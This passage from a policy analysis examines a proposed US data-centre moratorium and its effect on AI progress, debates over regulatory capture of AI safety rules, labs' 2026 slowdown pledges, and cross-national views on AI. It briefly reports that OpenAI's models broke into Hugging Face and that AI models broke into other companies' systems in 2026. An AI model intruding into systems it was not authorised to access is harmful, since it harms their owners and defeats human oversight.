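- By the end of the halt, new chips can do twice as much work on the same electricity.
- A lab can double the number of chips it uses for training by serving fewer customers.

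Only the first assumption comes from data, and the other three are round numbers for illustration. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the improvement in methods. Without a halt, compute would double four times in 28 months, a 16-fold increase. Methods would improve 4-fold, so effective compute would grow 64-fold, doubling every four and two-thirds months.

| What labs can use during the halt | Growth in effective compute | How far behind labs are after 28 months |
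|---|---|---|
| Better methods only | 4-fold | About 19 months |
| Better methods and new chips | 8-fold | 14 months |
| Better methods, new chips and chips taken from customers | 16-fold | About 9 months |

If labs can only improve their methods, they end the 28-month halt on construction where they would otherwise have been after a little over nine months, a delay of about 19 months. If they can also replace their chips and take some away from customers, the delay is only about nine months. The halt slows AI in every row, but the delay in the third row is a third of the 28 months that someone might expect.

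In the first row, the delay is the length of the halt multiplied by the share of progress that comes from new compute, which is two-thirds here. If methods improved twice as fast, the share would be a half and the delay would be 14 months. The example probably overstates the delay, because the largest site might not keep doubling every seven months even without a moratorium. But it could also understate the delay, because researchers need chips to test new training methods and a shortage could slow that work too.

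Epoch AI also estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This figure tracks the price of getting an answer of a certain quality from a finished model, not the improvement in training methods. That price can fall because chips get cheaper, companies cut their margins, or a small model has learned from the outputs of a large one. None of these necessarily makes it easier to train a model better than any that exists. Using the 13-fold figure in the example would wrongly cut the delay in the first row from about 19 months to about nine.

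The fall in prices does matter for misuse. If someone can already use a model to attack computer networks, stopping new data centres won't take that ability away, and more people will gain it as prices fall. A moratorium is therefore better suited to dangers from models that don't exist yet, such as loss of control.

### Existing sites, new chips and other countries

Labs would already have a great deal of compute when a moratorium began. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene can together draw about 2,800 megawatts, and methods for spreading training over several sites could let a lab train one model at more than one of them. A lab that took chips away from its customers would lose income and perhaps lose those customers to a rival, so it might not go as far as the example assumes, though it might if it thought it was close to a decisive advance.

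Whether companies could replace their old chips would make a large difference, about five months in the example, and would depend on what the law counts as an upgrade. A definition that covered chips would make the halt much stricter but also harder to enforce, because replacing a server rack, unlike constructing a building, doesn't show up in satellite images.

Companies might also build data centres abroad. The Sanders bill addresses this by forbidding the export of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. Those laws would provide for government approval of AI products, sharing of the companies' wealth and a local veto over data centres. Hardly any country has such laws, so the ban would at first cover almost the whole world, including close allies.

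The export ban would make it hard for an American lab to escape the halt by building in the Gulf or in Asia. It would do less to slow foreign labs that already have chips or can get them from non-American suppliers. China makes its own chips, and its labs would keep improving their models while American labs waited. Safety advocates who fear loss of control may still support the pause, because American labs are ahead and slowing them would delay the point at which AI becomes dangerous. People who fear Chinese military power more will see it as giving up the American lead. Neither the local bans nor Hawley's short call covers exports.

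The last step, from slower progress to greater safety, is the least certain. Extra time helps if researchers use it to learn how to control stronger models, or if Congress uses it to write good rules, but not if everyone spends it fighting over when to lift the halt. Companies could also save money, design sites and order equipment during the halt, then build everything at once when it ended. The largest data centres take up to two years to build, so companies wouldn't catch up immediately, but models might then improve faster than they would have without a halt, leaving less time to test each one.

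A halt would also help the companies that already have the most compute. Nobody could build a site to compete with New Carlisle, and anyone who needed chips would have to rent them from the existing owners, probably at a higher price. A moratorium that lasted for years would protect those companies from new competitors, which should trouble people who worry mainly about a few companies controlling AI.

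### What people worried about AI have asked for

The Sanders bill begins with a long list of warnings and calls for a slowdown that help show where safety advocates agree with the bill and where they don't. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, have called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and there is strong public support. Anyone who accepts those warnings has a good reason to want AI to slow down and to consider any method that might work.

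The advocates quoted in the Sanders bill were asking for limits on AI development itself, and none of them calls for a halt to construction in the quoted passages. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 2023, called on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't. A lab could have kept building data centres during that pause and used them as soon as it ended. The Sanders bill would stop construction but still let a lab train the most powerful model its existing chips allowed.

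A training pause and a construction halt would each partly fix the other's weaknesses. A training pause acts directly on what safety advocates fear, but outsiders would struggle to check that labs were obeying it, and labs could keep accumulating compute in the meantime. A construction halt is easier to check and limits how far labs could jump ahead later, but it does nothing about a dangerous model that can be trained in existing data centres.

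The heads of two labs have supported slowing AI development on conditions that a purely American halt would not meet. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Both run companies that profit from building AI, and it is easy to offer support on a condition that may never be met. But the same worry about other countries persuades many voters. The bill would withhold hardware from countries that don't follow, but it includes no plan for negotiating with them.

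The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a national halt would be "a blunt and economically costly response" to the real problem of who pays for the power. He would instead make developers pay for the generation and transmission they require. This would address the neighbours' concerns well, but not fears about the AI trained in the data centres.

### The moratorium as a bargaining tool

The best argument for a moratorium is that it would push companies to accept other rules, even if halting construction didn't make AI safer by itself. Now, if Congress fails to agree on AI, the companies can carry on as they like, so delay suits them. Under the Sanders bill, they couldn't build until Congress agreed, so their lobbyists would have to ask for a law instead of trying to prevent one. A lab that had resisted federal approval of its models might accept it in return for permission to finish a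 site it had already spent billions on.

Stopping construction until Congress acts would be leverage over the companies, because they care so much about building. It would also bring people who are angry about their electricity bills into a campaign for AI safety, and they greatly outnumber the people who would join over loss of control. They could support the bill just because they want construction to stop, without agreeing about extinction.

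Supporters of the moratorium would need as much Republican help to impose it as to pass any other AI law, and with that help they could pass mandatory testing directly. Using the moratorium to force safety rules therefore makes sense only if it is easier to pass than the rules themselves. It may be easier, since people can see data centres but not models, and senators can point to electricity bills. But letting the government block risky models was already very popular in Verasight's survey, so safety rules may not need to be tied to another issue to win public support.

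A bigger problem is that companies can make a separate deal with the neighbours, the largest group in the coalition. The neighbours want lower bills, less noise and a say over land, and a company with enough money can meet most of those demands without changing how it trains or tests its models. The evidence from 2026 points this way. Public anger led the House to pass a bill about the cost of electricity, and Trump offered to sign another, but neither bill regulated dangerous models. In E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress*, Hawley summed up the voters' message as "We do not want to pay more in energy."

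Leverage also depends on whether developers believe the halt will last. *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026) reports that Abbott announced the Texas moratorium in September, during the election campaign. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a scam that he would probably drop right after the vote. Abbott lost, and by 27 November he had lifted it. A developer who expected this would have had no reason to concede anything in the meantime. Hinojosa had promised her own moratorium until the legislature could pass protections. That would give companies more reason to bargain, because a new governor can wait for the bill.

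A moratorium in a federal statute would be much harder to drop than Abbott's, since Congress would have to pass another law to end it. That makes it a more believable threat, but also a riskier one. The Sanders bill sets so many conditions, from union jobs to the prevention of job losses, that Congress might never agree on a law that meets them all. The halt that supporters had presented as temporary would then become permanent or, more likely, Congress would repeal it without meeting any of the conditions. A shorter list would improve the chances of getting the condition that matters most for safety, federal review of models, though the review would have to cover models that labs use internally.

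Towns and counties also have leverage, but only over things they can regulate. They can demand financial guarantees or a limit on water use in return for a permit. No town has the staff to judge whether a model is safe, and a lab that objected to such a review would build elsewhere.

Sanders will need Republican votes in the new Congress, and Hawley's is the most likely. Hawley may be willing to discuss more than electricity, since he opened an investigation into OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face and asked experts at a Senate hearing who is liable "when AI goes rogue". But his condition for ending a moratorium is a guarantee on electricity rates, so a lab that had paid for its own power could then train any model it liked.

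## Are AI safety rules a case of regulatory capture?

Supporters of a data-centre moratorium hope to force AI companies to accept safety rules, but some of those companies have asked for rules themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Basu reported that in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI called for slower development. Critics on the right and the left suspect that companies asking for restraint expect to profit from it.

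Critics who call AI safety rules regulatory capture mean that the rules serve the industry instead of the public, but they disagree about what the companies want. Some think large labs want strict rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, while others think the labs want weak rules that change nothing.

### Where the idea comes from

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Only the state can force people to do things, and companies would like to use that power to get subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitute products or keep out new competitors. Stigler thought they often prefer keeping competitors out to receiving cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share of the money.

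The federal board that licensed American airlines, for example, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. Railways used state laws against lorries. Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

Stigler didn't think the largest firms always win, though, because small firms can have more influence in politics than their size gives them in the market. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, for example, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest got only 3.8%. This is relevant to AI because start-ups and their investors lobby too.

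Many later scholars thought Stigler had gone too far. An assessment in ProMarket 50 years later said that he "overclaims", and cited his most famous sentence as the main example. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can protect the public and still favour large firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators. The banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis had a similar effect, and many smaller banks closed.

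### What a critic has to prove

Regulatory capture is easier to allege than to demonstrate. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed economists' models of how companies influence regulators, including through job offers, selective information and threats, but found evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people diagnose capture far too readily. They compare it to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier, which is a good reason to question the son but not to convict him.

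One of the most quoted pieces of evidence for regulatory capture is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, to a railway president. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law that created the new railway regulator, because the regulator "is, or can be made, of great use to the railroads". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, though scholars have treated it as proof that the railways controlled the regulator.

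They define capture as regulation that consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To show that a rule fits this definition, a critic would need an independent account of what the public interest requires. The critic would also have to show that the rule departs from it in the industry's favour, that the industry worked for this, and that its efforts caused the departure. It is therefore not enough to show that a company supports a rule or benefits from it.

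Even a captured rule may be worth keeping. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it worse than having no rule. A law on testing AI models might, for example, prevent $100 million of harm a year at a cost of $60 million. Capture that reduced this net benefit would be weak if the benefits still exceeded the costs, and strong if the costs exceeded the benefits.

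- Without capture, the public gains 100 − 60 = $40 million.
- If lobbying makes the law $20 million worse, the public still gains 100 − 60 − 20 = $20 million. This is weak capture, and the remedy is to improve the law.
- If lobbying makes it $50 million worse, the public loses $10 million. This is strong capture, and repeal would be better than leaving the law as it is.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. If they are right, proving that a lab shaped a safety law is far from enough to show that the law should be repealed.

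### Who pays for a safety rule?

The classic worry about strict rules is that their fixed costs favour large companies. Suppose every AI company had to spend $1 million a year on lawyers, reports and tests. A large company could easily afford this, but a small one might have to close. An exemption for smaller companies reverses this advantage, because only large companies would have to pay.

| Company's annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost if firms with $500 million or less are exempt |
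|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% of revenue | Nothing |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The $500 million in the table is the revenue threshold in California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller developers covered by the law have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about the model and reporting serious incidents. For a company just above the threshold, $1 million in compliance costs would be about 0.2% of revenue.

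A company with $10 million in revenue is unlikely to be training a frontier model. An economist interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The price of compute keeps most start-ups from competing at the frontier, and it is far higher than the cost of writing a safety plan.

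Ball warns, however, that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover many more models, including those of small firms that may not be able to comply. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years, and far more companies could afford one. This is a good objection to a law based only on compute. SB 53's revenue test addresses most of it, since a start-up would still avoid the main duties however cheap training became. Ball would rather regulate frontier companies than individual models.

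Rules can also favour one large company over another. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to do it too. If one lab spends $50 million a year on safety testing and its rival spends $10 million, a law requiring $50 million adds $40 million a year to the rival's costs and nothing to the first lab's. This gives the first lab a commercial reason to support the law. But the public gets better testing from the rival, so this isn't capture unless the tests are a poor use of the money.

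### The charge from the right

David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about being afraid of what AI was becoming. Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

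Investors had been saying similar things for years. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen accused some chief executives of wanting "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He borrowed an old theory about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal drink while the shops were closed. R Street also uses the theory, with AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Under this theory, the advocates can be sincere, and their arguments could make a self-interested policy respectable.

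AI regulation may be particularly vulnerable to capture because the companies know much more than the government. The law professor Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that a few companies have a lot to gain or lose from each rule, while the cost to everyone else is spread thinly, so the companies will lobby harder. Dickinson adds that regulators who lack expertise will turn to the industry for guidance, and cites Thomas Metcalf, who argued in 2025 that AI is especially prone to capture. Dickinson would mostly rely on general laws about fraud, contracts and harm, which courts apply to every industry. This would leave lobbyists fewer rules to shape, but lawsuits usually come after the damage, which is a serious weakness if the damage could be catastrophic.

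Sacks's accusation doesn't fit SB 53 well. Anthropic endorsed the bill a month before his post, but the law applies to Anthropic in full and exempts start-ups from its main duties. He has a better point about the number of state laws, since a small company would find dozens of different laws harder to follow than a single federal one. But that argument is about who should regulate AI, and it doesn't depend on whether any lab supported the state laws.

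Altman's licensing proposal deserves more suspicion. A licence is the kind of barrier Stigler described, because a new company can't start until an official agrees. Established labs would have more lawyers to handle the process and would probably advise the agency on its standards. But a licence required only above a very high level of capability might keep out few companies that could otherwise have competed.

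Some companies that complain about regulatory capture would benefit from having no rules. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these complaints, and cite Andreessen's investment firm among their examples. The firm owns shares in AI start-ups, so it saves money if nobody regulates them. This doesn't make Andreessen wrong, but people who distrust Anthropic's support for rules because of its finances should apply the same test to his opposition.

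### Doom as distraction, and labs that write their own rules

Critics on the left also suspect the labs' motives, but think the labs are trying to avoid real regulation. In *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023) described chief executives and researchers who warned regulators about catastrophe while "proposing industry-friendly solutions". If politicians spend their time on a machine that might one day kill everyone, they may do less about the discrimination, surveillance or job losses that AI causes now. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that attention to text and image generation has left police and military uses ignored.

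Some people on the left go further and call the warnings advertising, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound impressive. The warnings may appeal to investors, but they have worked badly as a way to avoid regulation. A lab that wanted only to be left alone would do better to describe its models as useful but unremarkable, because politicians have used the warnings to justify banning superintelligence and stopping new data centres.

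The complaint that labs write their own rules is better supported. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how companies talk about evaluations, which test whether a model has a dangerous ability. Several labs have promised to add safeguards once a model passes some level of danger in these tests. The companies call the testing rigorous when explaining why the public can rely on their promises, but tend to emphasise how new and uncertain the science is when legislators propose binding rules.

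One of their examples is Anthropic's response to SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that the newness of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had told the US government that risk evaluation was still "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. Legislators weakened SB 1047 after objections from Anthropic and others, but Newsom still vetoed it.

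A test can be useful but too immature to put into law, just as doctors use some tests that they wouldn't want a legislature to make compulsory. But if companies can always say the science needs more work, they can postpone binding rules indefinitely. Yew and Judge call this "backburning", after the practice of lighting a small fire to stop a larger one. The labs' voluntary promises leave less room for the government to impose its own rules.

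Yew and Judge analyse what companies have said and how it could affect regulation. They don't measure whether legislators would otherwise have passed stronger laws, and they don't argue that the safety techniques are useless. Their article is good evidence that companies use safety research to argue for voluntary standards, but weaker evidence that those arguments changed the law, which a critic would need to show to prove capture.

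### Most of the lobbying is for weaker rules

If companies were using regulation to keep out competitors, people who watch them closely would probably worry about excessive rules. Wei and colleagues tested something close to this in January and February 2024 by interviewing 17 AI policy experts from governments, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. They contacted nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition.

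Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting (affecting which problems and solutions politicians discuss) as an important kind of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. One interviewee described a familiar agenda-setting argument, that the United States can't regulate AI if it wants to beat China. Another said companies like to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage.

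Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. The study used only 17 interviews, partly with people the researchers knew of or found through referrals, so it can't establish how common each tactic is, and the interviewees may have been more critical of companies than most. The interviews also took place before SB 53 and the disputes of 2026. Still, other evidence also suggests that companies try to influence policy. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. They also note that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

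Moss and Carpenter call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture" and think it is probably now much more common across the economy than attempts to build barriers to entry. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes an aggressive campaign to present AI regulation as needless bureaucracy. Industry money in elections and attempts to block state laws fit corrosive capture better than Stigler's theory. In *AI Policy for Whom?* (2025), Ericson, Carli and colleagues think the problem goes beyond particular companies. They call it "capitalist capture" and want AI policy to be explicitly anti-capitalist. This broader definition makes the charge much harder to test, because almost any law a market economy produced might count as captured.

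AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* counts cases of corporate influence described in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It looks for 27 patterns of influence and finds 249 cases. The count shows that reporters and scholars often describe such behaviour, but the articles came from periods when lobbying was unusually intense. It also doesn't measure how many of the cases changed a policy.

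The AI Act's treatment of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, shows how hard that last step is. Yew and Judge report that Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the Act, and the final version exempts much of it. But many non-profit developers also wanted the exemption, and there are good reasons to protect people who share software for free. To call the exemption capture, one would have to show that it harms the public and that legislators would not have adopted it without industry pressure.

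Companies can also try to shift legal duties onto others. One of the European experts interviewed mentioned attempts to move requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the firms that use them. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analysed this division with a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. They found that a weak standard for the specialist alone can backfire. Appropriate standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance compared with no regulation, because they commit each company to its share of the work.

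This result is theoretical, so it can't show how large the effect would be for real companies. But it suggests that a law aimed only at hospitals, banks or start-ups that use AI could please frontier labs and make the finished product less safe. A search for regulatory capture should therefore include the companies a rule leaves out.

### Do companies overwhelm regulators with evidence?

An American agency considering a rule usually invites public comments and must take them into account. A company with many experts could submit so much technical material that officials come to depend on it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in comments on AI.

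They began with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. After removing very short comments, duplicates and unusable files, they had 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the method against comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for the length of the comments.

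Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources, while universities and civil society groups cited nine or ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave some of the detailed work to them.

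Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters made more than half of all self-citations, and more of them were civil society groups than businesses. But 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that companies don't seem to gain control of AI regulators by supplying information through public comments alone. This is narrower than saying that companies don't control regulators. An official may trust a lab's unsupported statement about its own model because nobody else has seen the data. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about companies withholding information, which counting citations can't detect. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, congressional hearings and the press, where industry has a large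 advantage.

### What the labs did in the autumn of 2026

The accusation came back in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and other lab leaders also called for a slower pace. According to Basu, Trump's allies among Silicon Valley investors saw the warnings as "a cynical ploy by the field's dominant players" to get favourable rules. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed with Sacks that the labs could slow themselves down. He warned Congress against rushing into rules it didn't understand, though he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs to meet about safety.

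We can't infer much about a lab's motive from its call for a slowdown. A lab that feared its own technology would call for one, and so would a lab that wanted to protect its position, since a slowdown for everyone would keep today's leaders ahead. Support from several competing labs is a little harder to explain as an attempt to protect their positions, because a lab that is behind has less reason to want the ranking to stay the same. But all of them might gain from keeping out newcomers.

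If a lab refuses Sacks's challenge to slow down alone, that doesn't show whether it is sincere. A sincere lab might refuse because it fears being overtaken, and a cynical lab would refuse too.

Labs could try to solve this by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that labs could talk about safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

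The lawsuit shows that Sacks's advice carries a legal risk if labs follow it together, though it is only an accusation, and matching public statements don't prove a deal. The waiver is also ambiguous evidence of motive, because labs would need some protection to share safety research but would also ask for it if they wanted to limit competition. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

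On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

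This is better evidence of sincerity than a blog post because it sets Anthropic back without binding competitors. Anthropic did, to a limited extent, what Sacks had told it to do. But the setback may be small. Smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company that cared mainly about its reputation might also accept a six-week delay.

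Suppose someone thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that a sincere lab would have a 60% chance of making such a delay and a cynical one a 30% chance. After the delay, they should put the chance that Anthropic is sincere at about 67%. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to conclude that the delay makes the worst interpretation less likely without ruling it out.

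The forecasters' estimate also supports the labs' argument for rules that bind everyone. If a leading lab can pause a major training run for six weeks and postpone the danger by only a few days, voluntary restraint by one company won't help much.

### Why motives don't settle the question

A self-interested company can support a good rule. In the 1980s, DuPont came to support an international phase-out of chemicals of which it was the largest maker, and it stood to profit from selling substitutes. The phase-out was still a good idea, because the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Similarly, a test that finds dangerous models is useful even if the lab that proposed it hopes to embarrass a rival.

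Sincere people can also support bad rules. A researcher who is terrified of extinction might design a licensing system that protects three companies from competition for decades and makes nobody safer. A senator can't judge whether a particular bill would work by asking whether Amodei believes what he writes.

Motive is more useful for deciding which parts of a bill to read closely, since a company could use the details to turn a reasonable idea to its own advantage. The labs' general call for a slowdown didn't commit them to any particular bill, and Basu noted that the proposals in Congress didn't neatly match what the labs were asking for.

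| Rule | How large labs could turn it to their advantage | A design that would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for advanced models | Slow approvals keep out new competitors | A high threshold, published criteria and a deadline for decisions |
| Mandatory testing | The tests require only what the labs already do | Testers that the labs neither choose nor pay |
| Voluntary testing | It delays binding rules | A date on which testing becomes compulsory |
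| Pause for all labs | Today's leaders keep their lead | Public conditions for ending it that the labs don't control |
| Antitrust waiver for safety talks | The talks move on to prices or release dates | Officials present, a narrow subject and published records |

It matters who pays the testers and whether they publish their results. Yew and Judge compare private testers of AI models to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which had a reason to be generous because the banks whose bonds they rated paid their fees. A levy on all large labs could pay for testing without letting any of them pick the tester. Yew and Judge also note that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, often keeps its results private for reasons of security and intellectual property. Some secrecy is necessary if a result would help an attacker, but the public then can't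 check whether a lab fixed the problem.

Ball's proposal for several competing private certifiers has the same weakness if labs can choose the most lenient one, though he includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete. His plan could also help with the antitrust problem. He suggests that labs share safety information through a government body or private certifier, because sharing it directly could break competition law. That would give labs much of what they need from an antitrust waiver while involving a third party.

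Governments also need experts who don't depend on the industry. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding AI research independently of the companies. However, technical staff aren't automatically neutral. One former congressional staffer told Wei's team that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This could mean that experts prevent foolish laws, or that some of them have picked up the industry's assumptions. One partial remedy, listed by Moss and Carpenter, is to give someone inside the agency the job of arguing against the prevailing view. At an agency that tests AI models, this person could argue against the majority whether it wanted to approve a release or block it.

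## Do parties outside the United States divide in the same way?

Parties in other countries also disagree about AI, and the left is usually more worried than the right. The main difference from the United States is on the populist right. Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon accuse AI companies of harming working people, but across national parliaments the radical right mostly talks about AI and jobs the way mainstream conservatives do.

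### What members of 33 parliaments say about AI and work

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include Britain, Germany, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United States. They aren't a random sample, because the researchers needed official records that separated individual speeches.

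A search for words related to AI and automation, in each parliament's own languages, produced 19,411 speeches. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to select the 5,317 that connected AI to work. They also used it to record whether the speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. They didn't give the model the speaker's type of party. The model's judgement of whether a speech was about AI and work matched a human coder's in 97.8% of 538 speeches. It matched a second person's in 85.8% of a further 190, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

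AI and work is still a minor subject in parliaments. It came up in about 0.6% of speeches in early 2026, and different types of party gave it similar attention. They differed much more on what AI would do to workers.

| Type of party | Described AI as a threat | Described AI as an opportunity | Most common response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Less than a third | Regulate or restrict it |
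| Greens | More often than not | Less often than as a threat | Evenly split |
| Social democrats | About as often as an opportunity | About as often as a threat | Invest in it and encourage its use |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Invest in it and encourage its use |

The percentages leave out speeches with no clear view, and they can add up to more than 100 because one speech can mention both threats and opportunities. In Canada, a Liberal speaker linked public investment in AI to well-paid future jobs. A speaker from the New Democrats, who are to the left of the Liberals, said AI could replace workers and called for unemployment insurance and income support.

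The New Democrat's remedy was unusual. Compensation, which includes basic income and redistribution, made up only 2.3% of the responses speakers mentioned, while investment and adoption made up 55.2%. The yearly payments that Senator Bernie Sanders wants from a public wealth fund would probably count as compensation, so few politicians in these parliaments asked for anything similar.

The radical right's optimism is surprising, because earlier research found that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to support such parties. Chueri and Törnberg think these parties find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about regulating workplaces. That sounds more like David Sacks than Hawley. But the results are averages, which could hide a politician like Hawley in another parliament. If the speeches were spread evenly, there would be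 only about 20 for each type of party in each country.

Governing parties were also more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, even after the researchers allowed for the type of party, the country and the year. This difference was smaller than the one between left and right.

This evidence is about work and tells us very little about catastrophic risk. The study left out any speech about extinction, cyberattacks or testing frontier models that didn't also mention work. Even in the speeches that called for regulation, 36% of the material concerned copyright and protection for artists and the media. About 15% of the "threat" material was about falling behind in the AI economy, which is a reason to want more AI. A radical-left party might want strict limits on software that monitors workers and have no position on loss of control. The data also end before AI models broke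 into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026.

### What people in seven countries want

Left and right disagreed much less in a survey of the public. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. The respondents came from online panels, and the researchers weighted the answers by age, gender and education.

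Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology companies would write the rules, which would be either national or international. These three features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

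People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This difference was about four times as large as for either of the other features. It slightly understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1–7) | Preference for safety over innovation | Who should write the rules | Level |
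|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically significant | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Weaker | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
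| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International |

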